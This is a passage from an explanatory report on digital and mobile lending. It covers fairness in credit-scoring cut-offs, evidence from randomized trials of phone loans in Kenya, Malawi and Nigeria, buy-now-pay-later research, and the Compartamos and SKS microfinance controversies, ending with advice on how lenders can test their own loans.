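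The lender might be able to offer women larger loans safely, but the similar default rates don't show this, because the women's loans were smaller and people find small loans easier to repay. The men were also more likely to borrow for a business or a farm (50 percent against 40 percent), which may need a larger sum. A lender could test whether women would repay larger loans by raising the limits for a random selection of them and tracking repayment.

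Refusals are more worrying, but the evidence is thin. Among rural women, 22.7 percent reported failing to get a loan offer, compared with 6.4 percent of everyone in the survey. Judging by Smith's percentages, that is 5 of 22 women, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 45 percent. With the fullest set of controls, the extra disadvantage of being both rural and a woman was no longer statistically significant. Smith interprets the higher rate as the sum of the effects of gender and rural life. In the app's online reviews, 1.12 percent of women and 0.81 percent of men mentioned a refusal, a small difference that may partly reflect who writes reviews.

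Women in the survey were twice as likely as men to say they had needed help with the app (12.5 percent against 6 percent), though differences in education and access to formal finance may explain much of this. The survey covered only people who had already installed the app, so it left out women who don't have a smartphone or who share one, and they are probably the hardest to reach.

Smith also interviewed people who build and manage such apps, and concluded that they pay too little attention to how gender affects access. Smith argues that leaving gender out of a model doesn't make it neutral, because the remaining data can favour ways of using money and phones that are more common among men. This is plausible and fits the American audit, where a model without gender was inaccurate for women. But the Kenyan survey did not test the lender's model, so women's smaller loans could also be due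 to the amounts they requested or their incomes.

### A lower cut-off for poorer areas

Lenders can also change who gets a loan by keeping the same credit score but moving the cutoff for approval. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) tested this on American credit bureau records from 2000 to 2021 in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. They compared people in lower-income neighbourhoods, where the median income is below 80 percent of the surrounding metropolitan area's, with people everywhere else. Meursault and colleagues published a journal version in 2025.

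The researchers built credit scores and simulated a lender that picks the most profitable cut-off, assuming that one default loses as much as four good loans earn. With a single cut-off, the lender approved 91 percent of creditworthy people (those who went on to avoid serious arrears for two years) in better-off areas but only 85 percent in poorer ones. The gap arises because scores are noisier in poorer areas, as they are for thin-file borrowers.

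The researchers then lowered the cut-off in poorer areas until creditworthy people had the same chance of approval everywhere. Nobody in other areas lost a loan, and simulated profit fell by about 0.6 percent with the more advanced of their two models.

The effect on borrowers was larger. In poorer areas:

- The share of people who would get a loan and repay it rose from 58.6 to 68.2 percent.
- The share who would get a loan and default rose from 2.3 to 4.1 percent.

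For about every five people who gained a loan they could repay, one would get a loan they couldn't. About 16 percent of the newly approved people would default, compared with roughly 4 percent of those approved before. A lender that lowers its cut-off to widen access should expect to harm some of the people it lets in and should plan for this, for instance by starting new borrowers on small loans.

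These shares don't quite fit the profit figure. If four good loans offset one default, an extra 9.6 good loans and 1.8 defaults per hundred people would slightly raise the lender's profit, not lower it. It is safer to treat the 0.6 percent loss as small than as exact. The simulation also assumes that people would repay a new loan as they repaid their existing debts, and that everyone pays the same price for a loan.

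A lender about to install a better model can use part of the added profit to widen access. In the simulation, switching from the simpler model to the more advanced one raised profit by more than separate cut-offs reduced it. By doing both at once, the lender closed a gap of 7 points and still earned about half a percent more than before. The balanced policy in Athey and colleagues works on the same principle. The time to make this choice is before the new model goes live, because giving up some of the higher profit will feel like a loss once the lender is used to it.

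Separate cut-offs and better calibration are remedies that can have opposite effects on approvals. Correcting the American platform's score would have reduced approvals for Black applicants, while lowering the cut-off in poorer areas raises approvals there but also increases defaults. Where groups differ in risk, or in how well the data describe them, a lender generally can't give them equal approval rates, equal chances for creditworthy people and equal returns at the same time, so it has to choose which of these it means by fair access. It is uncertain whether American law would allow separate cut-offs by area.

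### How to check who a lender reaches

The checks below need the lender's application records, including refusals. They are easiest to run when the lender is about to change its model.

The first step is to choose which groups to compare, based on the lender's stated mission. If the lender claims to serve poor people, it needs some measure of applicants' income or poverty, even if only from a survey of a random sample. Gender, rural or urban address, and whether the person has a credit record are worth including almost anywhere. Combinations such as rural women are also useful, but only if they include enough applicants. To detect a 5-percentage-point difference in approval rates near 50 percent, a lender needs about 1,600 applicants in each group.

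Running the old and new approval rules on the same applicants shows who gains and loses access, while comparing this year's borrowers with last year's can hide a loss. Suppose a lender had 10,000 applicants last year, 40 percent of them women, and approved half of the men and half of the women. Women received 2,000 loans, 40 percent of the total. This year half of the 10,000 applicants are women, and a new model approves 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women. Women again receive 2,000 loans, 40 percent of the total, so the lender's annual report would show no change, but the old rule would have approved 2,500 of this year's women.

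**Look at several rates for each group.** Any one of them can look good while another gets worse.

| Rate | What a gap may mean | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants, compared with share of local adults | The group doesn't know about the loan or can't use the app | Some people don't want a loan |
| Approval rate | The model or cut-off turns the group away more often | Differences in actual risk |
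| Approval rate among people who would repay | The lender refuses good customers in the group | Can't be measured without repayment data on people normally refused |
| Amount and APR offered | Equal approval rates hide worse terms | Differences in income and in the amount requested |
| Actual default rate, compared with the predicted rate | The score is miscalibrated for the group | Everyone the lender refused |

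The third rate is the most informative and the one lenders are least likely to have. They could measure it by approving a random sample of applicants just below the cut-off. Credit bureau records are a cheaper substitute, since they show whether refused applicants kept up with their other debts.

To separate new access to credit from switching between lenders, the lender can ask a credit bureau how many of a group's newly approved borrowers had another loan, or an offer of one, in the months around their application.

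A lender can work out how much profit it would give up by lending to a different mix of people. It can rank applicants by expected profit, as in the example with fifteen people, then replace the least profitable approvals one at a time with the highest-ranked refused applicants from the group it wants to reach. The cost of each swap is the difference in expected profit. If the first hundred swaps cost $3 each and the next hundred cost $10 each, the board can decide where to stop. Even if it decides against any swaps, it will know how much profit it would have given up to reach those people.

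## Whether borrowers end up better off

Reaching more people does good only if the loans help them. Repayment, like repeat borrowing, is weak evidence that they do, because someone can repay by skipping meals or borrowing from a cousin.

*Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, by Burlando, Kuhn and colleagues, reports an experiment with a digital lender in sub-Saharan Africa. A random selection of customers who were 90 to 150 days overdue got text messages offering a plan to repay in four weekly instalments, while others got ordinary reminders. The offer raised the share who paid anything from 16 to 25 percent, and about 80 percent of those who cleared their debts took another loan. The lender's figures improved, but the researchers found no gain in borrowers' welfare beyond restored access to credit.

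### Random approval and score cut-offs

Researchers can use either a lottery or a score cut-off to estimate what would have happened to borrowers without the loan. If a lender assigns loans by lottery, any later difference between winners and losers comes from either the loans or chance.

Economists can estimate the effect of loans by comparing applicants just above and just below a lender's cut-off score, a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores 600 or more, and surveys 1,000 people just above that line and 1,000 just below it. A year later, 40 percent of the upper group and 46 percent of the lower group have missed a rent payment. A few points of score make little difference to anyone's prospects, so the loans probably caused the 6-percentage-point gap. If only half of the approved people borrowed, and none of the refused ones did, borrowing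 reduced the chance of missing a rent payment by about 12 percentage points on average. This is little evidence of how loans would affect people whose scores are far from 600.

Economists had already tested microcredit in randomised trials, and *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (Fava, 2024) summarises research that found small or negligible average effects. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports that access to loans from Compartamos, a large Mexican microlender, reduced an index of depression by 0.045 standard deviations, a very small amount. Results from the South African lender that approved some marginal applicants at random are more encouraging. The original study found net benefits to borrowers on several outcomes, but the income data are too imprecise to show whether borrowers earned more. Another study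 of the same experiment found fewer symptoms of depression among men, along with more stress.

### Three studies of phone loans

The main evidence on mobile instant credit comes from Kenya, Malawi and Nigeria. *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri, 2019) covers M-Shwari in Kenya, and *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2023) covers Kutchova in Malawi. Björkegren and colleagues ran a trial of a smartphone lending app in Nigeria.

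| | M-Shwari | Kutchova | Nigerian app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who got access | People above a score cut-off | People above a score cut-off | Half of applicants, whatever their score |
| Price | 7.5% for 30 days | 10% for 15 days, plus late fees | 15–22% a month, no late fee |
| Typical loan in the study | $3–5 | $1.40 | $15 at first |
| Period covered | 18 months | about 9 months | about 3 months |
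| Clearest effect | 6.3 points fewer gave up expenses after a shock | 12 points more were satisfied with their finances | Well-being rose by 0.28 standard deviations |
| No clear effect on | Total spending, savings, assets | Debt, savings, coping with shocks | Income, spending, savings, coping with shocks |

The Kenyan result concerns how households cope with bad luck, such as an illness, a lost job or a failed harvest. Almost nine in ten households just below the cut-off had suffered such a setback in the previous six months, and 68 percent of those had cut their spending because of it. Access to M-Shwari lowered that share to about 62 percent, though the true fall could be anywhere from under 1 point to about 12 points. Families were also 4.9 points less likely to forgo medical spending, according to Robinson and colleagues. Crossing the cut-off raised the share who borrowed from M-Shwari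 by only 24 points. If access helped only those additional borrowers, it made them about 26 points less likely to cut their spending, which is a large effect for such small loans.

In Malawi, the lender's scoring firm had rated 590,000 customers, and the researchers surveyed a sample with scores close to the cut-off. Among people just below it, 55 percent were satisfied with their financial well-being, compared with about 67 percent just above. Only 34 percent of those just above it had borrowed, and they had borrowed an average of $5.70 in total. If only borrowers gained, loans this small would have had to make about a third of them newly satisfied, which seems unlikely. Perhaps people felt safer knowing that they could borrow. The result could also be partly due to chance, since most other measures of financial security rose too little to distinguish from no change.

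The Nigerian trial has the strongest design. Björkegren and colleagues randomised 46,937 people who had installed the app and later interviewed 1,618 by phone. Among applicants who would normally have been refused, automatic approval raised well-being enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the improvement came from fewer symptoms of depression. The gain was more than twice the average effect of cash transfers on mental health (0.105 standard deviations), even though approval led people to borrow only about $30 more.

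This evidence deserves somewhat less weight for two reasons. Borrowers still owed 46 percent of the money when the interviewers called, so many answered before they knew how hard repayment would be. They also had to reply to a text message to take part, and someone avoiding a debt collector may not reply to strangers. The researchers weighted the answers to allow for different response rates, but weighting can't show how the people who didn't respond would have answered.

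The lender also randomly varied the maximum first loan, from about $3 to $36, and a larger offer had no detectable effect on well-being. This fits the idea that people valued being able to borrow when they needed to more than the money itself. Most had borrowed for short-term needs, and approval led them to borrow less from friends and family, which may have spared them some embarrassment.

The Nigerian study detected no effect on resilience, but it could easily have missed one as large as Kenya's. On the Kenyan study's measure, the Nigerian estimate was a 0.7-point change, with a plausible range from about −12 to +14 points. Robinson and colleagues say in their review that financial health improved in Nigeria, but the change was not statistically significant in the study itself. Like the draft, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit*, the version published in 2025, finds higher well-being and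 no large effect in either direction on income, spending or resilience.

### Newer studies and larger loans

The most favourable result comes from a Kenyan lender that began approving some rejected applicants at random in 2018. *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) compares 5,023 of these borrowers with 4,352 similar applicants who stayed rejected. The borrowers reported 20.8 percent higher income than the rejected applicants and were 23.5 percent more likely to have work. Phone data also showed that they travelled to more places and handled larger sums.

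The researchers saw someone's income only if that person applied for another loan, so borrowers who defaulted or decided never to borrow again would tend to drop out of the comparison. The incomes also come from loan applications, and people who have borrowed before may have learned that reporting a higher figure helps. To address the first problem, the researchers checked data that the app collected whether or not people reapplied, and found similar gains in transactions and travel. But those data don't cover income or people who deleted the app, so the 20.8 percent seems to be tentative evidence of an effect rather than a reliable estimate of it.

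Most phone loans are too small to pay for an investment, so a trial of farm credit in Ghana is a useful comparison. *Access to Digital Credit for Smallholder Farmers* (Karlan, Lambon-Quayefio and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,372 farmers who had applied digitally for fertiliser and other supplies on credit. The loans were worth up to about $75 and cost 4 percent a month, with no repayments for the first three months. The lender, Farmerline, approved two-thirds of the farmers at random. The approved farmers invested more, but their harvests, sales and profits did not clearly rise, and the researchers could rule out a gain in crop profits of more than 15 percent.

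Delivery was a large part of the problem. Only 59 percent of the approved farmers received a loan, and only 171 of all 621 loans arrived within the promised 30 days. Fertiliser that comes too late for the planting season leaves the farmer with a debt and little benefit. Farmers who got their supplies on time had much larger harvests and sales, but they were not a random group. Some simply lived closer to Farmerline's local agent.

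Smartphone loans are larger still, and the lender can lock the phone remotely when a payment is late. *The Welfare Benefits of Pay-As-You-Go Financing* (Gertler, Green and colleagues, 2025) studies a Mexican lender that randomly varied prices and down payments for 28,786 people. It estimates that access to the loans was worth as much to customers as a 3.4 percent rise in income over two years. The experiment had no group without access, however, so this figure comes from a model of how people choose and repay loans. The model assumes that customers have no other way to finance a phone, which is why the paper treats the result as an upper bound. It also assumes that customers are rational, which matters just as much, because a model in which people never borrow by mistake will rarely show that a loan harmed them.

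The study is more informative about how the benefit is split between the lender and its customers. The lender earned 143 to 201 percent a year. If competition brought that down to 25 percent, the customers' gain would rise from 3.4 to 6.0 percent of income, according to the model. In a separate trial, Gertler, Green and Wolfram, in *Digital Collateral*, found that securing school-fee loans with a lockable solar power system cut defaults by 19 percentage points and raised the lender's return by 49 percentage points. Those are gains for the lender, and a borrower who repays to keep the power on may or may not be better off for having borrowed.

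### Later debts and credit scores in rich countries

American evidence on buy now, pay later is mixed. *Buy Now Pay (Pain?) Later* (deHaan, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used bank records of 10.6 million people and found that new users soon paid more in overdraft charges and credit card interest than nonusers. But the loans may not be the cause, since losing a job could lead someone both to use pay-in-four loans and to overdraw. An early draft acknowledged this problem, as the Atlanta Fed's *Consumer Research Finds an Association Between BNPL and Overdrafts* (2023) points out. The study also compared people according to their earlier shopping habits, which should have less to do with sudden misfortune. This comparison strengthens the case that the loans caused some of the extra charges and interest.

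Two CFPB economists found no such damage in a June 2025 study. According to Payments Dive, first-time users did not build up other debts or become worse at repaying them, and they showed no clear increase in several signs of financial distress. The CFPB had reported in January 2025 that people were using more of their credit card limits before their first pay-in-four loan, which suggests that at least some of their financial trouble began before that loan.

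The two sets of findings are compatible if automatic instalments trigger overdraft fees without causing people to miss other loan payments. The Federal Reserve (2026) found in its household survey that 21 percent of buy now, pay later users had paid a late charge, an overdraft fee or a similar bank fee because of it, rising to 43 percent among those who had used it for groceries or food delivery. Overdrafts affected 18 percent of users with less than $100 in savings, compared with 4 percent of those with $2,000 or more. An average across all users would mostly reflect people at little risk.

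Some people may also buy more. *Buy Now, Spend More, Pay Later* (Jose, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports an Irish experiment in which participants spent 4.39 percent more with buy now, pay later than with a debit card.

Studies of larger fintech loans also disagree. In one of two studies summarised by Chen and colleagues, Di Maggio and colleagues found that Upstart borrowers were less likely to default on credit cards and had better credit scores. In the other, Di Maggio and Yao (2021) found that fintech borrowers were more likely to default and that their borrowing costs fell only for a short time. The difference could come from which borrowers were studied or when their outcomes were measured. Someone who uses a new loan to clear a credit card pays less interest and may see their score rise, but if they run up the card again, they owe money on both.

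A lender that claims to build credit should therefore report scores a year or two after the loan. With phone loans, there may be no score to report. Airtel, the phone company behind Kutchova, told borrowers that it would report defaulters to credit bureaus, but its staff said that it had not started as of January 2023. Borrowers who repaid reliably gained a higher limit with that one lender. In Kenya, by contrast, lenders have reported millions of people to the bureaus, according to reports cited by Robinson and colleagues.

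### Debt stress, hidden charges and abusive collection

No trial of phone loans has found clear harm on average, but descriptive studies have found rising debt stress, concealed prices, overcharging, fraud and predatory collection. These studies also found that the most vulnerable people were more exposed to fraud and exploitation. Innovations for Poverty Action and the Center for Effective Global Action, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed both kinds of evidence in a joint report.

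Kutchova's published terms gave a late fee of 2.5 percent, but it charged 12.5 percent. Brailovskaya and colleagues discovered this only when they received the loan records. Borrowers repaid just 38 percent of loans in full and on time. The researchers wrote on VoxEU that borrowers repaid another 47 percent in full but late, and paid an average of 27 percent in fees on these loans instead of 10. Some had enough in their mobile money accounts to pay on the due date, so they gained nothing from paying late.

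The researchers gave a random group of customers a 15-minute phone lesson on the costs and risks of borrowing. The lesson slightly increased demand for loans, apparently because many customers had thought the loans were even more expensive. Because the group took out more loans, the share who defaulted at least once also rose, by 1.6 percentage points from 19.7 percent.

Borrowing from several lenders at once can turn a small debt into a serious one. In a 2018 survey cited by Björkegren and colleagues, 27 percent of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding. Robinson and colleagues mention many anecdotal reports of people using one digital loan to repay another, like the customers in Nairobi who owed money to five or six lenders. In India, unlicensed apps collected debts so aggressively that the central bank had hundreds of them banned from Google's app store.

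Even polite debt collection can harm borrowers. In the trial with overdue borrowers, Burlando and colleagues found that messages telling people they could borrow again once they had repaid may have increased their stress and made them feel less financially secure. If so, threats presumably do more harm.

Surveys and complaints show that these things happen, but not how often or whether the loan caused the distress. Survey answers can also be too favourable. In Nigeria, 94 percent of people surveyed said they did not regret borrowing, although 23 percent of borrowers had defaulted at least once.

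### How both can be true

Part of the gap arises because serious harm can be rare among borrowers and still affect many people. If a lender has 4 million customers and seriously harms 1 percent of them, 40,000 people have reason to complain. A survey of 1,618 customers would include about 16 of them, too few to change its averages much.

Loan size matters too. In half of the studies that Innovations for Poverty Action counts, the average loan was below $3. Fees on a $1.40 Kutchova loan could reach at most about 46 cents, which is unlikely to ruin a borrower. So the trials are weak evidence that a $500 loan is safe. There is some evidence that risk grows with the amount. Robinson and colleagues describe an experiment in East Africa in which doubling the credit limit on airtime loans raised the probability of default by about 14 percentage points.

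Short follow-up is a less complete explanation. Three months is too soon to judge the effects in Nigeria, where people who repay become eligible for larger loans and most of their borrowing may lie ahead. But the longest of the three studies, at 18 months, found a benefit. Nobody has measured the effects of default well, and they may take years to appear.

Averages can also hide people whom loans make worse off. Fava developed a way to estimate the smallest share of people that a loan must have harmed. Suppose 30 percent of refused applicants end the year with an income below $1,000, compared with 50 percent of similar applicants who were approved. The loans must then have pushed at least 20 percent of approved applicants below $1,000. Fava makes such gaps easier to find by using machine learning to predict incomes from people's characteristics. He applied the method to five microcredit trials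 that showed no clear average effect on income.

| Trial | Lost income, at least | Gained income, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Egypt | 26.0% | 21.3% |
| Philippines, 2006 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Philippines, 2010 | 14.5% | 26.1% |
| South Africa | 2.8% | 12.4% |

These are minimums, and the true shares could be much higher. In Egypt, where the trial compared larger loans with smaller ones, the share who lost could be anywhere from 26 to 79 percent. The method doesn't show how much anyone lost, and some of these households may have made a sensible investment that happened to fail. Nobody appears to have applied the method to phone loans yet, but so many phone borrowers pay late that the loans probably leave some of them worse off.

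Finally, the lenders in these studies are probably better than most. Operators of fraudulent apps have no reason to let economists examine their records, and the Nigerian lender charged no late fees. The Malawi researchers describe the three lenders as relatively reputable. This explanation has limits, though, because one of the three was charging five times its advertised late fee. Joseph and Baag (2026) go further in *Fintech Lending*, arguing that borrower distress results from how the whole industry rewards growth, but they offer no new data.

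Small loans and better-behaved lenders seem to explain the most. A lender therefore can't use these trials as evidence about its own loans. If its loans are larger, its fees are higher or its collectors are more persistent than those in the trials, it needs its own test.

### How a lender could test its own loans

Chen and colleagues note that consumer lenders commonly approve some rejected applicants at random to check their scoring models. To learn whether the loans make borrowers better off, lenders would also have to follow the applicants who stayed rejected.

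1. Choose one main outcome in advance, such as missing a rent or utility payment, and decide how large a change would matter.
2. Take applicants just below the cut-off and approve half of them by lottery. Keep the loans small, and don't report these borrowers to a credit bureau if they default, since the lender expected more of them to fail.
3. Have an outside firm contact everyone, including people who defaulted or deleted the app, once after the first loans fall due and again a year or more later.
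4. Compare everyone approved with everyone refused, whether or not they borrowed. Comparing only borrowers with nonborrowers would undo the lottery.
5. Publish the result whatever it is, along with the share of people in each group who suffered something severe, such as eviction.

The number of people the test needs depends heavily on how many borrow because of the lottery. For an outcome that affects about half of applicants, a test with about 4 ÷ *d*² people in each group has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of *d* between the groups. Suppose the lender hopes that a loan cuts a borrower's chance of missing a bill by 10 percentage points.

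| Extra share who borrow because of approval | Expected gap between groups | Completed surveys per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 10 points | 400 |
| 60 points | 6 points | 1,100 |
| 37 points (as in Nigeria) | 3.7 points | 2,900 |
| 24 points (as with M-Shwari) | 2.4 points | 6,900 |

If take-up is the same as in Nigeria, the lender needs about 5,800 completed surveys. If three-quarters of people answer, as in one of the Malawi surveys, it has to enrol about 3,900 people in each group. Paying each respondent $9.50 in airtime, as the Nigerian researchers did, would cost about $55,000. Lending to the extra borrowers would cost less, about $9,400 if each took one loan and the lender lost $6.50 per loan, as in the earlier example of lending to people with a 20 percent default risk. With applicants' consent, bank or bill-payment records could replace many of the interviews and would include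 people who don't answer the phone.

A lender too small for this can hold the lottery later, after applicants have chosen an amount and accepted the terms. Nearly everyone who wins will then take the loan. Some of the losers will borrow elsewhere, but if the share who borrow is at least 80 percentage points higher among winners than among losers, about 625 surveys per group would be enough.

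## What outside investors did to microfinance

Even a good test of a lender's loans can go out of date, because new owners can change the lender. Microfinance has the longest record of such changes, since many of its lenders began as charities and later took money from investors who wanted a return. Critics feared mission drift, in which a lender gradually moves away from the borrowers or terms that its social aim called for. The two most disputed cases are Compartamos in Mexico and SKS in India, which each sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 billion.

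### The Compartamos share sale

Compartamos started in 1990 as a charity making tiny loans to poor women, mainly in rural areas. In 2000, with about 64,000 borrowers, it moved its lending into a for-profit company to raise more money. The fullest account of what followed comes from CGAP (2007), a donor-funded research group on finance for the poor. CGAP had a stake in the outcome, having given the charity $2 million in 1996.

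In April 2007 the owners of Compartamos sold 30 percent of the company for about $450 million. Their whole stake had cost about $6 million, so on paper their money had doubled every year for eight years. Compartamos issued no new shares, so none of the $450 million went into loans. About five-eighths went to organisations with a public purpose: the original charity, the American nonprofit ACCION, and the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm. Private individuals received more than $150 million.

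CGAP attributes part of the price to luck, since fund managers wanted Mexican shares and had few to choose from. But it thinks the largest part came from Compartamos's profits, and so from its interest rates. The table shows where borrowers' money went in 2005.

| Per $100 of loans, 2005 | Compartamos |
|---|---|
| Interest income | $88.30 |
| Running costs | $36.40 |
| Cost of funds | $13.60 |
| Provision for bad loans | $3.40 |
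| Tax | $11.30 |
| Profit after tax | $23.60 |

Borrowers also paid value-added tax, which took their cost above 100 percent a year. The median microfinance lender worldwide earned 30.9 percent. Compartamos's loans were unusually small for Mexico, so its costs alone would have kept the rate high. Still, profit before tax was about 40 percent of its income, compared with about 15 percent at Oportun in the third quarter of 2026. CGAP calculates that if Compartamos had accepted a return on equity of 15 percent, which is normal for a Mexican bank, instead of 52 percent, its yield would have been 68 percent rather than 86. On an average balance of $440, each borrower would have saved about $80 a year.

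### Was the growth worth the price?

The defence of those profits is that they paid for growth. Compartamos's number of borrowers grew by 24 percent a year in its last four years as a charity and by 46 percent a year afterwards, reaching 616,528 by the end of 2006. At the earlier rate, it would have had about 233,000. The commercial strategy may therefore have brought loans to about 380,000 more people, most of whom would otherwise have had to wait or borrow elsewhere.

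CGAP accepts that fast growth was good for poor Mexicans, but doubts that it required such high interest rates. Compartamos had only $1.35 of debt for each dollar of shareholders' money, so it had some room to borrow more. After 2000, development banks and social investment funds were also competing to invest in well-run microfinance lenders. Selling them new shares would have diluted the existing owners' stakes, so those owners would have borne the cost of cheaper loans.

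Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for founding Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, objected to the approach. He said in a BusinessWeek interview excerpted in NextBillion's *Online Extra* (2007) that microcredit "was created to fight the money lender, not to become the money lender". Grameen charged 20 percent interest and funded its loans from savings deposits. Carlos Danel, co-chief executive of Compartamos, replied that its rates suited the product and had fallen by 30 percent in six years as the company became more efficient. He and his fellow chief executive, Carlos Labarthe, held that only the prospect of profit would persuade people to lend to the poor, according to the World Bank's *Muhammad Yunus challenges Compartamos bank*.

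Yunus's comparison with Grameen is a little unfair, because a loan officer costs far more in Mexico than in Bangladesh. But a remark in the same article suggests that Compartamos also had pricing power. A regional manager with 5,600 borrowers guessed that cutting the monthly rate from 4 percent to 3 would bring in 1,000 more. A 25 percent price cut would then raise customer numbers by only 18 percent, so a lender seeking only profit would keep its rate up. This is one manager's guess, but it fits CGAP's view that Compartamos had been close to a monopoly.

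The flotation doesn't seem to have made Compartamos's loans more expensive. Its yield was 72.8 percent in 2009, down from 86.3 percent in 2005, according to the Center for Global Development. CGAP dates the conflict between borrowers and owners to 2000, when private investors first came in. Public-purpose organisations still held about two-thirds of the shares until the sale, so they could have insisted on lower rates, but apparently didn't. CGAP concedes that it attached no conditions on future interest rates or profits to its own grant, because it had expected the founders' motives or competition to keep both reasonable.

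### Andhra Pradesh before the crash

In India, the speed of lending caused more trouble than its price. Microfinance lenders there had 10 million loan accounts in March 2007 and 26.7 million three years later, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Sub-Committee of the Central Board of Directors* (2011). Outstanding loans rose almost fivefold, from 38 billion to 183 billion rupees, so the average balance per account rose about 80 percent. Banks and other financial institutions supplied over three-quarters of the for-profit lenders' funds. About 30 percent of microfinance loans were reportedly in one state, Andhra Pradesh, which also had a large government-backed programme of village savings and loan groups.

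CGAP's *6 Questions for SKS* reports that SKS was the largest of these lenders and had grown by 165 percent a year since 2004. An Associated Press investigation, published by Lincoln Daily News (2012), describes how it kept up that pace. From December 2009 to February 2010, just before it filed for its share sale, SKS ran a sales drive called "Incentives Galore", with prizes worth up to ten times an agent's average monthly salary. Under SKS's training rules, a loan officer should have formed about 12 borrower groups a month and at most 36, but one formed 273. Current and former staff said SKS halved the days spent training borrowers and that staff no longer had time to check what a borrower owned.

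SKS went public in July 2010. Unlike Compartamos, it raised new capital, $155 million, which could finance more loans. Investors paid about 40 times its yearly earnings, according to CGAP's *SKS IPO Success and Excess*, so they were counting on profits to grow several times over. CGAP warned at the time that these investors might press managers for profit at clients' expense. The crisis broke less than three months later, so most of what went wrong in the lending happened before the new shareholders arrived. Private equity investors had joined earlier, and the preparations for the share sale probably mattered more than the sale itself.

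### The collapse, and who caused it

In October 2010, after reports of suicides among people in debt, the state government issued an emergency ordinance restricting microfinance lenders. By January 2011, collections in the state had fallen from 99 percent to under 20 percent of the amount due, according to *Effects of Reserve Bank of India (RBI) Regulations on Public Sector Lending* (2011). New lending fell from $1.13 billion to $1.9 million, according to *Microfinance in India* (2011), a paper critical of the state.

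Borrowers' finances can't have worsened that much in three months. Most of them must have stopped paying because the ordinance made it hard for lenders to collect, or because they thought they no longer had to. This is fairly certain, and so is the damage in other states. Lenders with money stuck in Andhra Pradesh had to lend less elsewhere, to borrowers who had done nothing wrong. Breza and Kinnan's *Measuring the Equilibrium Impacts of Credit* uses data from 25 for-profit lenders to compare districts by how much credit they lost. Wages, earnings and consumption fell in the districts that lost more credit.

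The lenders' role in the deaths is disputed. The state government compiled media reports of more than 200 suicides in late 2010 and blamed microfinance companies. NDTV's *SKS employees abetted farmer suicides, finds investigation*, another version of the Associated Press story, cites documents and interviews indicating that an inquiry commissioned by SKS linked its employees to at least seven deaths. The inquiry described verbal harassment, forced pawning of belongings and sit-ins outside borrowers' homes. SKS denied responsibility and denied commissioning any independent inquiry. According to MicroCapital, SKS said it had been cleared in 14 of 15 cases, with one pending. Seven cases would be grave, but they can't show that microfinance caused most of the 200 deaths or that the suicide rate rose.

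Researchers also disagree about whether microfinance had put the state's households deep in debt. Average household debt there was 65,000 rupees, compared with 7,700 nationally, according to Ghiyazuddin and Gupta (2012). But CGAP's *Who's the Culprit?* describes a survey that found 93 percent of rural households owed money to someone, while only 11 percent owed it to a microfinance lender. David Roodman's *Amount × Collection Practices = Debt Burden* (Center for Global Development, 2012) notes that the government-backed groups had lent about three times as much as the microfinance companies. It adds that the companies seemed to collect more aggressively, and a smaller debt can do more harm if the collector is harsher.

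An average of 11 percent can also hide people in deep trouble. One woman who died owed $2,400 to eight companies. In survey figures quoted by the Reserve Bank, borrowers used about a quarter of microfinance group loans to repay old debts, so the 99 percent repayment rate probably depended partly on new lending. The share was similar for the government-backed groups, at a fifth.

The state had its own motive for acting against the companies because they competed with its programme. It complained that they poached members from its groups, a charge that the Reserve Bank's committee recorded but did not examine in depth. The most defensible reading is that the lenders' growth and collection methods harmed some borrowers and gave the government an opportunity to act against them, and that the government's response then turned a problem in one state into a national credit shortage.

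### How to tell whether a lender has drifted

Neither case shows whether investors push lenders away from the poor. To measure this, researchers usually start with the average loan balance divided by national income per person, on the theory that poorer people borrow less. In 2005 the ratio was 5.4 percent at Compartamos and 43.5 percent at the median microfinance lender.

The ratio can rise without anyone losing access. Suppose a lender gives every new client $100 and every returning client $200. In its first year it has 100 new clients and an average loan of $100. Two years later it has 50 new clients and 150 returning ones, and the average is $175, though new clients still get $100. If clients' businesses prosper and they ask for larger loans, the average rises further, and this success can be mistaken for drift. The average can also rise because a lender adds some large loans to better-off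 people and uses the profit to keep serving its poor clients.

Compartamos's average loan rose from $127 in 1999 to $440 in 2006, which some critics took as a sign that it was moving away from poor clients. CGAP was unconvinced, because Compartamos had decided that its limit on first loans was unnecessarily low, and when it offered a range of sizes, nearly all new clients chose the largest. An average loan of only 5.4 percent of Mexico's average income per person doesn't prove that the clients were poor either, because most Mexicans earn far less than that average.

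The other common measures have weaknesses too.

| Measure | Why it can signal drift wrongly | Why it can miss drift |
|---|---|---|
| Average loan ÷ income per person | Clients prosper or stay longer | Better-off people take small loans from several lenders |
| Share of women | The lender adds a product, such as farm equipment loans, that more men want | The lender replaces poor women with richer ones, or husbands use the money |
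| Share of poor clients | Clients escape poverty and stay | Staff record incomes carelessly, or the poverty line is out of date |

A better measure is how poor new clients are when they join, tracked year by year, because it doesn't penalise a lender whose long-standing clients do well. CGAP suggests looking at where a lender opens branches, which strongly affects how poor its clients are. Outsiders can often check branch locations on a map, whereas public data seldom show clients' incomes.

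### Profit and subsidy across many lenders

*Microfinance Meets the Market* (2009), by the economists Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch, compared 346 microfinance lenders across countries, with nearly 18 million borrowers in total. At the median nonprofit, 85 percent of borrowers were women, and interest after inflation was about 25 percent a year. At the median microfinance bank, the figures were 52 percent and 13 percent, and the loans were much larger.

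Commercial lenders generally charged less than charities because charities made smaller loans, which cost more per dollar lent. Compartamos was unusual in combining very small loans with very high profits. The difference in loan size doesn't establish that commercial lenders moved away from poorer borrowers, since they may have served better-off people from the start.

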